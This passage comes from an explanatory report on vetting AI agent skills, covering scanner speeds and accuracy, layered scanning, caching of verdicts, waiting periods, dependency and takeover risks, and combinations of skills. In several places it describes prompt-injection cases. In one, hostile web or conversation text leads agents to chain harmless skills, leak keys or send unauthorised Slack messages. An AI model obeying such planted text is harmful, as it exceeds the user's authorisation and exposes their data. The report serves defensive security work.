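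An exception process covers urgent requests for skills that have not been approved. Each exception should name the version, the people who may use it, the files and accounts their agents may reach, the manager who accepts the risk, and an end date. For example, a team could use a skill for two weeks on a virtual machine with a test account. Without this process, employees may copy the skill's folder onto their machines. The company would then have no record of who installed the skill and not know whom to warn if it turned out to be malicious.

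A company that checks the skills it imports has much less to review than a marketplace. In Yang and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner with a language model flagged 17% to 18% of benign skills. At that rate, a company that imports 20 skills a week would have three or four to review. Liu and colleagues reported that an experienced reviewer needs 15 to 30 minutes per skill, so the reviews would take one to two hours a week.

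### Measured times

The table gives published times per skill, except for the last row, which covers software packages. Each range in Yang and colleagues' results spans the averages for three language models.

| Check | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify, static analysis | 0.0005 s | Complete scan, averaged over a run of 540 skills |
| SkillSieve, first layer | 0.04 s on average; 0.13 s at the 95th percentile | **Partial:** one of three layers |
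| ClawHub's static rules | 0.05 s | **Partial:** one component of ClawHub's audit |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 1 s | **Partial:** no language-model stage |
| SkillSieve, second layer | Typically 2 to 5 s | **Partial:** one of three layers |
| Cisco's scanner, rules only | 4 s | **Partial:** no language-model stage |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 25 s | Complete scan |
| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 22 to 69 s | Complete scan |
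| SkillSpector with a language model | 21 to 160 s | Complete scan |
| skill-vetter, a review by a coding agent | 70 to 137 s | Complete scan |
| AI-Infra-Guard, a review by an agent | 110 to 271 s | Complete scan, but only one component of ClawHub's audit |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, final reasoning | 109 s median; 434 s at the 95th percentile | **Partial:** excludes static analysis and the trial run |
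| Truong-Le and colleagues, trial run | Up to 300 s | **Partial:** a time limit, not a measurement |
| npm's scan before release | About 5 minutes; sometimes 15 or more | The whole wait between publication and availability |

The SkillFortify time in the table comes from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), and the SkillSieve times come from Hou and Yang. Hou and Yang also timed SkillFortify and report about 5 seconds per skill, some 9,000 times as long as the time in the table. The shorter time comes from scanning all 540 skills in one run after a warm-up, which spreads the program's startup time over the whole collection. Different hardware and skills may also explain some of the gap. Someone who scans one skill at a time can expect a time closer to the longer one.

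The choice of language model can affect scan time as much as the choice of scanner. SkillSpector took 21 seconds with GPT-5.4 through an online service and 160 seconds with Qwen3.6 on the researchers' own hardware. Yang and colleagues switched off Qwen3.6's reasoning for AI-Infra-Guard because a single audit would otherwise have taken more than 1,000 seconds.

Slower checks were not generally more accurate. Across the 12 combinations of scanner and language model, the slower ones tended to have slightly lower F1 scores, though 12 results are too few to establish a trend. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek-V4 took the longest, at 271 seconds, and missed 20% of the malicious skills. An extra minute can still be worthwhile. SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 took 21 seconds and flagged 22% of benign skills, while skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 took 78 seconds and flagged 6%, with nearly the same recall.

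More evidence can shorten the reasoning stage of a check. When Truong-Le and colleagues gave this stage only the skill's content, it took a median of 320 seconds. When they also gave it the results of the static scan and trial run, the median fell to 109 seconds, excluding the time needed to produce those results. If the trial run used its full 300 seconds, the trial run and reasoning stage together would typically take nearly seven minutes.

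### Staged scanning with SkillSieve

These times suggest running a fast check on every skill and slower checks only on those the fast check can't clear. SkillSieve, which Hou and Yang published in April 2026, does this in three layers.

The first layer combines text patterns, code parsing and metadata into a score between 0 and 1. A skill that scores below 0.3 passes without further examination. Hou and Yang chose this threshold because the lowest-scoring malicious skill in their benchmark scored 0.35. The layer took 31 minutes to scan the 49,592 ClawHub skills and sent 13.9% of them to the second layer.

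There, a language model examines four questions in parallel: whether the instructions match the stated purpose (A), whether the permissions are necessary (B), whether the skill conceals anything (C), and whether its files are consistent with one another (D). Each answer is a risk score between 0 and 1, and the total is

R = 0.35·A + 0.25·B + 0.25·C + 0.15·D

The questions run in parallel, so the wait is only as long as the slowest answer takes. A skill whose answers add up to at least 0.4 goes to the third layer. Each answer can add at most 0.35, so reaching that total takes suspicious answers to at least two questions.

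SkillSieve's third layer is a panel of three models from different companies. If their verdicts differ, the models read one another's evidence and vote again. Two votes for "malicious" make the verdict final. If only one model still votes that way, SkillSieve blocks the skill provisionally and sends it to a person.

Hou and Yang tested the system on 55 malicious and 335 benign skills. The first layer sent all the malicious skills and 106 benign ones to the second layer, which sent all the malicious skills and 28 benign ones to the panel. The panel reduced the benign ones to 5 but cleared 3 malicious skills. It agreed immediately on 76 of its 83 cases and left 4 for human review, including 1 malicious skill.

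Waits can differ greatly between skills that go through the same layered scan. Suppose a marketplace scans 1,000 skills, nearly all benign, and 14% go on to the language model, which takes 5 seconds. Suppose also that the panel takes one minute, since Hou and Yang report no time for it, and that human review takes a day. In the benchmark, 28 of the 106 benign skills that reached the model (26%) went on to the panel, and three of those 28 ended in human review.

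| Skills out of 1,000 | Last check needed | Wait per skill |
|---|---|---|
| 860 | First layer | 0.04 seconds |
| 103 | Language model | 5 seconds |
| 33 | Panel | About 65 seconds |
| 4 | Human review | A day |

The average wait for the automated layers is

0.04 + 0.14 × (5 + 0.26 × 60) ≈ 3 seconds

If every skill went through all three layers, each would wait about 65 seconds, so escalation removes 95% of the automated delay. Four day-long waits for human review add 346 seconds per skill, which raises the average to nearly six minutes, even though 86% of the skills still finish in a fraction of a second. A marketplace that reports only its average delay would give authors a poor idea of how long they will wait.

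The share of skills that need the slower layers also varies. It was 14% on ClawHub and 27% in a test of 52 packages for Feishu, ByteDance's workplace platform. The language model then cleared 13 of the 14 flagged Feishu packages. At 27%, the average automated delay in the example would nearly double.

Hou and Yang also tested a shortcut that accepts a small trained model's verdict and skips the later layers when the model is very confident that a skill is malicious. It reduced the number of skills sent to those layers from 161 to 109 and added two false alarms. The reduction would probably be much smaller in a marketplace, where few skills would receive such a confident malicious verdict.

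### Reusing verdicts

A scanner can store its verdict under the hash of the skill's files and return it immediately when it receives the same files again. If 200 employees install the same version of a skill and the scan takes 110 seconds, the first waits for the scan and the other 199 get the stored verdict, so the average wait is about half a second.

How often this works depends on what the hash includes. ClawHub's February procedure added the publisher's details and version history to the zip file before computing its hash, so the same skill uploaded from another account would have a different hash and need a new scan. A hash of the skill's files alone would match for both copies, and could also reveal that someone had republished a blocked skill under a new name, if the files were unchanged.

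A stored verdict can become outdated even if the skill stays the same, because a scanner with new rules or a new model may detect something it missed before. The verdict should be stored with the scanner's version and settings, so that an upgrade triggers a new scan. Scanner updates are also the reason for daily re-scans of files that can't change. Reusing the stored verdict would save time but detect nothing new.

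Storing verdicts makes a language model's results more consistent, because everyone who submits the same files gets the same answer. A wrong verdict is also repeated until someone corrects it, so an organisation should be able to replace a stored verdict after a review.

Storing a separate verdict for each file would save more time after an update, since the scanner would only need to read the changed files. But it would miss attacks split across several files. For example, a changed line in SKILL.md might tell the agent to run an unchanged script on a folder the script was never meant to read.

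### Waiting before adopting a new version

Some software developers wait before installing a new release of a package, a practice known as a cooldown. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, can refuse releases younger than a chosen age. Users of skills could do the same, keeping the old version for a week and installing the new one only if nobody has reported a problem.

Waiting before installing a skill can help because other people often discover attacks quickly. Waiting a day would have avoided the malicious Axios releases, and waiting a week would have avoided most of ClawHavoc, though not the skill that was still available after nine days. No practical delay would have helped against the credential-stealing package that stayed on PyPI for years.

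One objection to waiting a week before installing a release is that someone has to install it first. If people discover attacks only when they are harmed, making everyone wait just postpones the discovery by a week.

Scanners and researchers can examine a release as soon as it is public, without installing it on a working computer, so malicious releases can still be found while users wait. The researchers who exposed ClawHavoc could have done the same work if every user had waited a week. A week's wait also allows seven more daily re-scans, which can use new rules and reports.

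This reply holds only if somebody examines the skill, which is unlikely for an obscure skill on a site without a scanner. Attacks that appear only during real use are also harder for researchers to find in advance. A waiting period therefore works best together with a scan at publication and another by the user at the end of the wait.

When an update fixes a security weakness, waiting to install it leaves the user exposed in the meantime. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 updates is malicious and that others discover 80% of these within a week. Waiting a week then avoids a malicious update 0.08% of the time. If 5% of updates fix a weakness, and an attacker would exploit 1% of those weaknesses on the user's machine during that week, waiting causes harm 0.05% of the time. Waiting is then slightly better, provided both kinds of attack do equal damage. If attackers would exploit 2% of the weaknesses instead,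 waiting causes harm 0.1% of the time and installing immediately is better.

A single waiting period for all updates is therefore a poor rule. An organisation can wait a week for new features and less for security fixes, but the publisher's description is not enough to justify a shorter wait, because an attacker who has taken over an account can call a malicious release an urgent fix. Before shortening the wait, the organisation should check that an independent source, such as a public vulnerability database, has reported the weakness, and compare the new version with the old one. It can still scan the release first, since even the slower scans in the table take only minutes.

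## Coverage and the meaning of a clean result

A scan result covers only the content the scanner reads, the behaviours it can recognise, and the time of the scan. A harmful skill can get a clean result if the harm falls outside any of these limits.

### What "no findings" means

Suppose a scanner reports no findings for the harmless meeting-minutes skill. The user can conclude that that version of the scanner, with those settings, found nothing it was designed to detect in the files it read that day. The result doesn't show that the task board is trustworthy, or that next week's version of the skill will behave the same way.

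A clean result does make it less likely that the skill is malicious. If r is the scanner's recall and a its false-positive rate, a clean result multiplies the odds that the skill is malicious by

(1 − r) / (1 − a)

Truong-Le and colleagues' system has a recall of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.08, so a clean result multiplies the odds that a skill is malicious by about 0.16. If 1 in 500 skills is malicious, a skill with a clean result has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being malicious. Most of the reassurance comes from the low prevalence, since 499 of every 500 skills were harmless before scanning.

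A scanner can also report no findings because it skipped something. Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026), in *Scan Before You Install*, describe a scanner that records such omissions. They ran it on 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, and a language model reviewed the instructions of 1,553. The other 34 had instructions longer than the 120,000-character limit, so the scanner marked their reviews as incomplete. The scanner traces data only through Python, JavaScript and shell scripts. If a skill's script is in another language, a clean result is no evidence about where that script sends data.

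A useful report would therefore give the hash of the files, the scan date, the scanner's version and settings, and anything the scanner skipped, none of which is shown by a green tick beside the skill's name.

### Material outside the folder

Many skills rely on material outside their own folders. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that 8.9% depended on other skills, 15.5% on software packages and 22.3% on external services. These dependencies can have dependencies of their own. If meeting-minutes used a second skill to format dates, and that skill installed a package, someone who read only the meeting-minutes folder would not see the package's name.

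Such indirect dependencies are common. Of the packages that Jia and colleagues traced, 72% of those from npm and 73% of those from PyPI came in through another skill. For Axios, which attackers compromised in March 2026, 98% of the dependencies were indirect. A user who heard about the attack and searched their skills' own files for "Axios" would therefore have missed nearly all the skills that relied on it. Those skills did not necessarily install the malicious versions, which were available for only three hours.

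The analysis also led the researchers to copies of clawhub1, a known malicious skill, in a public repository, and they reported the copies to the developers. Their figures depend on a program they wrote to recognise dependencies in both prose and code. It reached an F1 of 0.95 on a benchmark they labelled themselves, so the percentages are probably close but not exact.

Jia and colleagues recommend that skill authors keep a record similar to a lockfile, the list of exact versions that many software projects store with their code. A scanner could then fetch and examine the same versions the user will receive. But *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill's full set of dependencies may not exist when an agent finds the skill, or even when the agent loads it. The format lets scripts fetch what they need,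 and no check before installation can examine dependencies selected later.

### Changes after approval

A verdict covers only the files as they were when scanned, but most skills don't change often. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) reconstructed the histories of 3,159 skills and found a median of two revisions between the first and last versions. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 84,200 skills with more than three recorded changes each and found that, even in this more active group, frequent changes were concentrated in a small number of complex skills closely tied to a software project. Scanning every new version would therefore take few scans for a typical skill and many more for the few that change frequently.

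A skill still needs a new scan after an update intended to make it safer. Huang, Cao and colleagues compared scanner results before and after changes that developers appeared to have made for security reasons. Only a small fraction of the changes lowered the reported risk. The developers may have fixed little, or the scanner may have failed to detect their fixes.

Files can also change because a stranger registers the old name of a renamed GitHub account. GitHub blocks this only for repositories above a certain number of downloads. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills open to this kind of takeover, 77 on Skills.sh (in five repositories) and 44 on SkillsDirectory (in two).

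Holzbauer and colleagues found an opportunity for attack but don't report that anyone had used it. The true number of exposed skills may be higher, because they tested only repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They had to register each test account by hand. A scanner could have correctly assessed one of the 121 skills before a takeover, but users would no longer receive the scanned files afterwards.

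The researchers recommended that the two sites distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does, so that users receive the files the site scanned. On a site that only lists skills, a single user or company can get the same protection by pinning, because the installer can compare the hash and refuse files that don't match.

Re-scanning, as ClawHub does daily, can find what an earlier scan missed. On a listing site, it can also find files that have changed, but only after a delay. If changes happen at random times, the next daily scan comes an average of 12 hours later, and the next weekly scan three and a half days later. Anyone who installs the skill in the meantime gets files that haven't been scanned.

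The user's own copy can change too, because an agent that can write files may be able to edit its skills. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that the software running an agent should prevent it from changing a loaded skill without a person's approval. The software would record the skill's hashes before and after an approved change, and check the new version before the next session. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) similarly treats every update to a skill in a repository as a new submission, whose origin, dependencies and permissions the repository checks again before replacing the old version.

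None of this controls what an unchanged skill reads from the internet, such as money-radar's list of products.

### Skills that do harm together

A user can also install two skills that are harmless separately but dangerous together. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, a backup skill copies login keys into a shared folder, and a debugging skill uploads recent files from that folder to a public site. Each skill has a legitimate purpose, but an agent that follows hostile text on a web page might use one after the other and publish the keys. A marketplace can't fully check for this because it doesn't know which other skills a user has. The check has to happen at installation, when the new skill and the existing ones are on the same machine.

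The scanner by Gandhi and colleagues first examines each skill separately, which they call local analysis. It uses text patterns, data tracing, checks on where software comes from, and a comparison of declared and actual capabilities. A language model also reviews the instructions. These checks produce candidate findings, which another model call accepts or rejects. To accept a finding, the model must quote evidence that the behaviour exists, that content outside the user's control can influence it, and that the result would exceed what the user authorised.

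The researchers tested local analysis on the 5,520 skills in a public collection called SkillTrustBench. Recall was 95.05% and the false-positive rate was 7.06%, so the scanner missed about 192 of the 3,877 malicious or suspicious skills (1,014 were labelled suspicious) and wrongly flagged about 116 of the 1,643 normal ones. If these rates held in a marketplace with 20 malicious skills among 10,000, the scanner would catch 19 and raise about 700 false alarms.

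Most of the accuracy came from the language model. On a subset of 556 skills, the model's review followed by validation caught 95.8% of the harmful ones. Adding all the fixed rules raised this to 96.0% and left the false-positive rate at 4.6%. Validation mattered much more when the rules were on, since without it the rules and the model together flagged 33.5% of normal skills.

Local analysis also looks for weaknesses that skill authors create by accident. In the 1,587 skills from popular repositories, it reported 59 findings, and three outside analysts confirmed 53. The confirmed findings represented 41 distinct vulnerabilities, none in a malicious skill. The analysts rated only one of the 53 findings as high severity and 41 as low. A scanner designed only to detect malice could correctly clear all of these skills and still leave their users exposed to the weaknesses.

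The second part, composite analysis, represents the skills as a network. It connects two skills if one writes a file or setting that the other reads, or if one calls the other by name. A language model can suggest further connections through the agent's conversation. The scanner then applies seven rules to the network. One of these rules raises an alert if a path leads from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out.

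On SCR-Bench, a collection of skill combinations, composite analysis caught 665 of 668 risky sets and wrongly flagged 9 of the 657 others. A language model that read each set without the network caught 657 of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 362 of the others. The network therefore helped mainly by reducing false alarms. SCR-Bench was the only public collection of labelled combinations available to the researchers, so these results may not apply to other kinds of combination.

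Among the 1,587 real skills, the researchers confirmed two dangerous combinations. One joined a skill that searches past conversations with another developer's skill that sends messages through Slack, a workplace chat service. In 12 trials with hostile text in the conversation history, an agent using GPT-5.2-Codex sent an unauthorised message twice, and an agent using GLM-5 did so seven times. Examining the skills alone could not have revealed this difference in risk between the models.

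Most scanners leave the user to accept or reject a flagged skill. This one also proposes a repair, which can be a substitute skill, a change to the code or instructions, or a stricter setting in the agent. Gandhi and colleagues tried to test the repairs for 55 findings, the 53 local ones and the two combinations. Forty-seven repairs stopped the attack in all three trials and still let the skill do its legitimate task. Six gave partial protection. The researchers couldn't test the other two because the isolated environment blocked the substitutes from being installed.

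These results are encouraging for users who need a particular skill, but the researchers tested each repair only against the attack they had written for that weakness. They also acted as the user during the tests and withheld approval for the harmful step. A real user might approve it, especially after many similar requests.

### Skills from unfamiliar sources

SkillScreen and LatentTriad both did worse on skills from sources that were not in their training data. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined 13 public sources, including the similarly named *MalSkillBench*, to test other detectors for the same weakness. After they removed duplicates and skills with contradictory labels, 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills remained.

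The researchers trained three simple detectors that classify a skill by the words or letter sequences in its instructions. One test split the data randomly, so skills from the same source could appear in both the training and the test data. In the hardest test, the researchers kept all skills from three of the sources out of the training data and used them only for testing. They scored the detectors by Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding malicious skills and for finding benign ones.

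Macro-F1 ranged from 0.882 to 0.932 on random splits but only from 0.653 to 0.665 on the unseen sources. Near-copies explain little of the drop. When the researchers prevented similar malicious skills from appearing in both halves of the data but still mixed the sources, the best detector's score fell only from 0.932 to 0.916.

The drop came mostly from false alarms. On the unseen sources, the best detector still caught 95.6% of malicious skills, but it also flagged 340 of 545 benign ones (62.4%), compared with 9.4% on random splits. It had apparently learned what benign skills look like in its training sources and flagged those written in other styles. The high recall is weak evidence that it can recognise new attacks, because it flagged most of the benign skills too.

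Wang and colleagues ran three existing scanners on the same unseen sources. The last column shows what a clean result from each detector would mean in a marketplace where 1 in 500 skills is malicious, if the measured rates held there.

| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged | Malicious skills among those with a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained detector | 95.6% | 62.4% | 1 in 4,300 |
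| Cisco's scanner | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1 in 510 |
| SkillSpector | 0% | 0.55% | 1 in 500 |
| SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% | 1 in 340 |

A clean result from Cisco's scanner or SkillSpector would be almost no evidence that a skill is safe. A clean result from SkillFortify would be slight evidence that the skill is malicious, because in this test SkillFortify flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones. A clean result from the trained detector is much stronger evidence of safety, but only 38% of benign skills would receive one.

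These figures describe restricted versions of the scanners. Wang and colleagues gave them only the main instruction text, without scripts or other files, and ran SkillSpector without its language model. The same tools would probably do better with every analyser switched on. The hardest test also changed several things at once, including the attack types, the style of the skills and how people had labelled them, so it can't show how much each affected the results.

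Developers who advertise a scanner's accuracy should therefore say where the test skills came from. If they trained or adjusted the scanner on skills from the same collections, the figure is closer to the random-split result than to what a new marketplace should expect. They should also report recall and false alarms separately, because a single score of 0.665 would not show that the detector still catches most attacks but is unusable for automatic blocking. The mix of attacks matters too. One source supplied 2,755 of the 3,320 skills that Wang and colleagues could classify as running or delivering harmful code, so developers working without that source would have had few examples of such attacks.

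In research that Gandhi and colleagues review, people who tried to get harmful skills past scanners often succeeded, and their own scanner has not yet been tested this way.

### The risk of false confidence

Displaying clean results might do more harm than good if they can mean so little. CertiK, a security company, argues that marketplace reviews create a false sense of security. According to U.Today's *CertiK Flags Security Risks in AI Agent Marketplaces*, the company points out that a "benign" label means only that the review detected no threat. It wants platforms to assume that some malicious skills will pass and to focus on limiting the damage. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) argues more narrowly that a catalogue presenting scanned skills as vetted "asserts more than a scan supports".

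Supporters of scanning accept that it is imperfect. When OpenClaw's maintainers introduced VirusTotal scans, they cautioned that the scans were "not a silver bullet", The Hacker News reported. PCQuest's *AI agent skills are quietly becoming a major security risk* describes the scans as one more signal for users to consider, and says they reduce exposure to known malware and the most obvious attacks. Those attacks do real damage, and even a simple check could have found many of ClawHavoc's harmful commands.

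Whether the label helps depends on how much more risk people take because of it. Let E₀ be a user's exposure without a check, meaning the number of skills installed multiplied by the average harm a malicious one would do. Let E₁ be the exposure once clean labels have made the user less careful. If the user never installs a flagged skill, the check still reduces the expected harm as long as

E₁ / E₀ < 1 / (1 − r)

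With a recall of 85%, exposure would have to grow more than 6.7 times to cancel the benefit. With a recall of 50%, it would have to double. Cisco's scanner reached a recall of 2.5% on unseen sources, and at that level an increase of 3% would be enough.

Few people would install seven times as many skills because of a clean label, but the label can increase the potential harm per installation by much more than that. Someone might have tried an unknown skill on a spare laptop with a test account, where it could do perhaps $10 of damage. If the label persuades them to use their main computer, which has $10,000 in a cryptocurrency wallet, their potential loss grows a thousandfold, and even a scanner with 99% recall offsets only a hundredfold increase.

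CertiK's objection is therefore a good reason to keep other safeguards after a clean result, but not to stop scanning. Nobody appears to have measured how much these labels change what users do. A marketplace could easily reduce the problem by replacing "benign" with something like "no known threats found in these files on 3 October".

### Measures for what a check misses

Other measures can cover the gaps. The examples below are for meeting-minutes.

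| Gap | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside material turns harmful | Limited permissions | The skill can connect only to the task board |
| The scanner doesn't recognise a harmful behaviour | Isolation at run time | The skill runs in a container with the meeting notes and one key |
| The files change after approval | Monitoring | The agent compares the hash before loading the skill and warns the user of any change |
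| Two harmless skills do harm together | Limited permissions | The user must approve any transfer of minutes to another service |
| An attack gets past all of these | A prepared response | The company knows who installed the skill and which keys to replace |

Permissions help only if the software running the agent enforces them. Listing tools in a skill doesn't restrict the skill to those tools, so CertiK recommends that each skill declare the resources it needs and that the platform block everything else. Permissions for single actions may still be too broad. In the Slack example, the user had allowed the agent to read old conversations and to send messages, but had never agreed to let it send those conversations to a stranger.

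Gandhi and colleagues' scanner searched for a replacement for that Slack skill and found eight candidates. Only one both worked with the agents in the test and sent messages through a tool with its own enforced permission. With that skill, the user could keep automatic approval for ordinary commands and still confirm every Slack message. Two other candidates instructed the agent to ask the user first. The researchers count such instructions as partial protection, because hostile text could cause the agent to ignore them.

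Isolation limits the damage from attacks that no scanner detects, since a program in a container can't steal files kept outside it. But isolation can't protect the data that the skill needs for its work. A malicious version of meeting-minutes would still have access to the minutes, and limits on its network connections would have to stop it from sending them elsewhere.

Monitoring can catch a change in the files or an unexpected connection, but an alert about an upload may arrive after the data has left. Monitoring works better for slow harm, such as a skill sending out a few documents each week. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) recommends a log of every change to a collection of skills, including additions, merges and removals. Such a log would help investigators work out which version of a skill an agent was using on the day of an incident.

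A prepared response deals with the remaining risk, but only as far as victims can recover what they lost. A company can respond faster if it keeps records of approved versions and installations, because they show which machines are affected.
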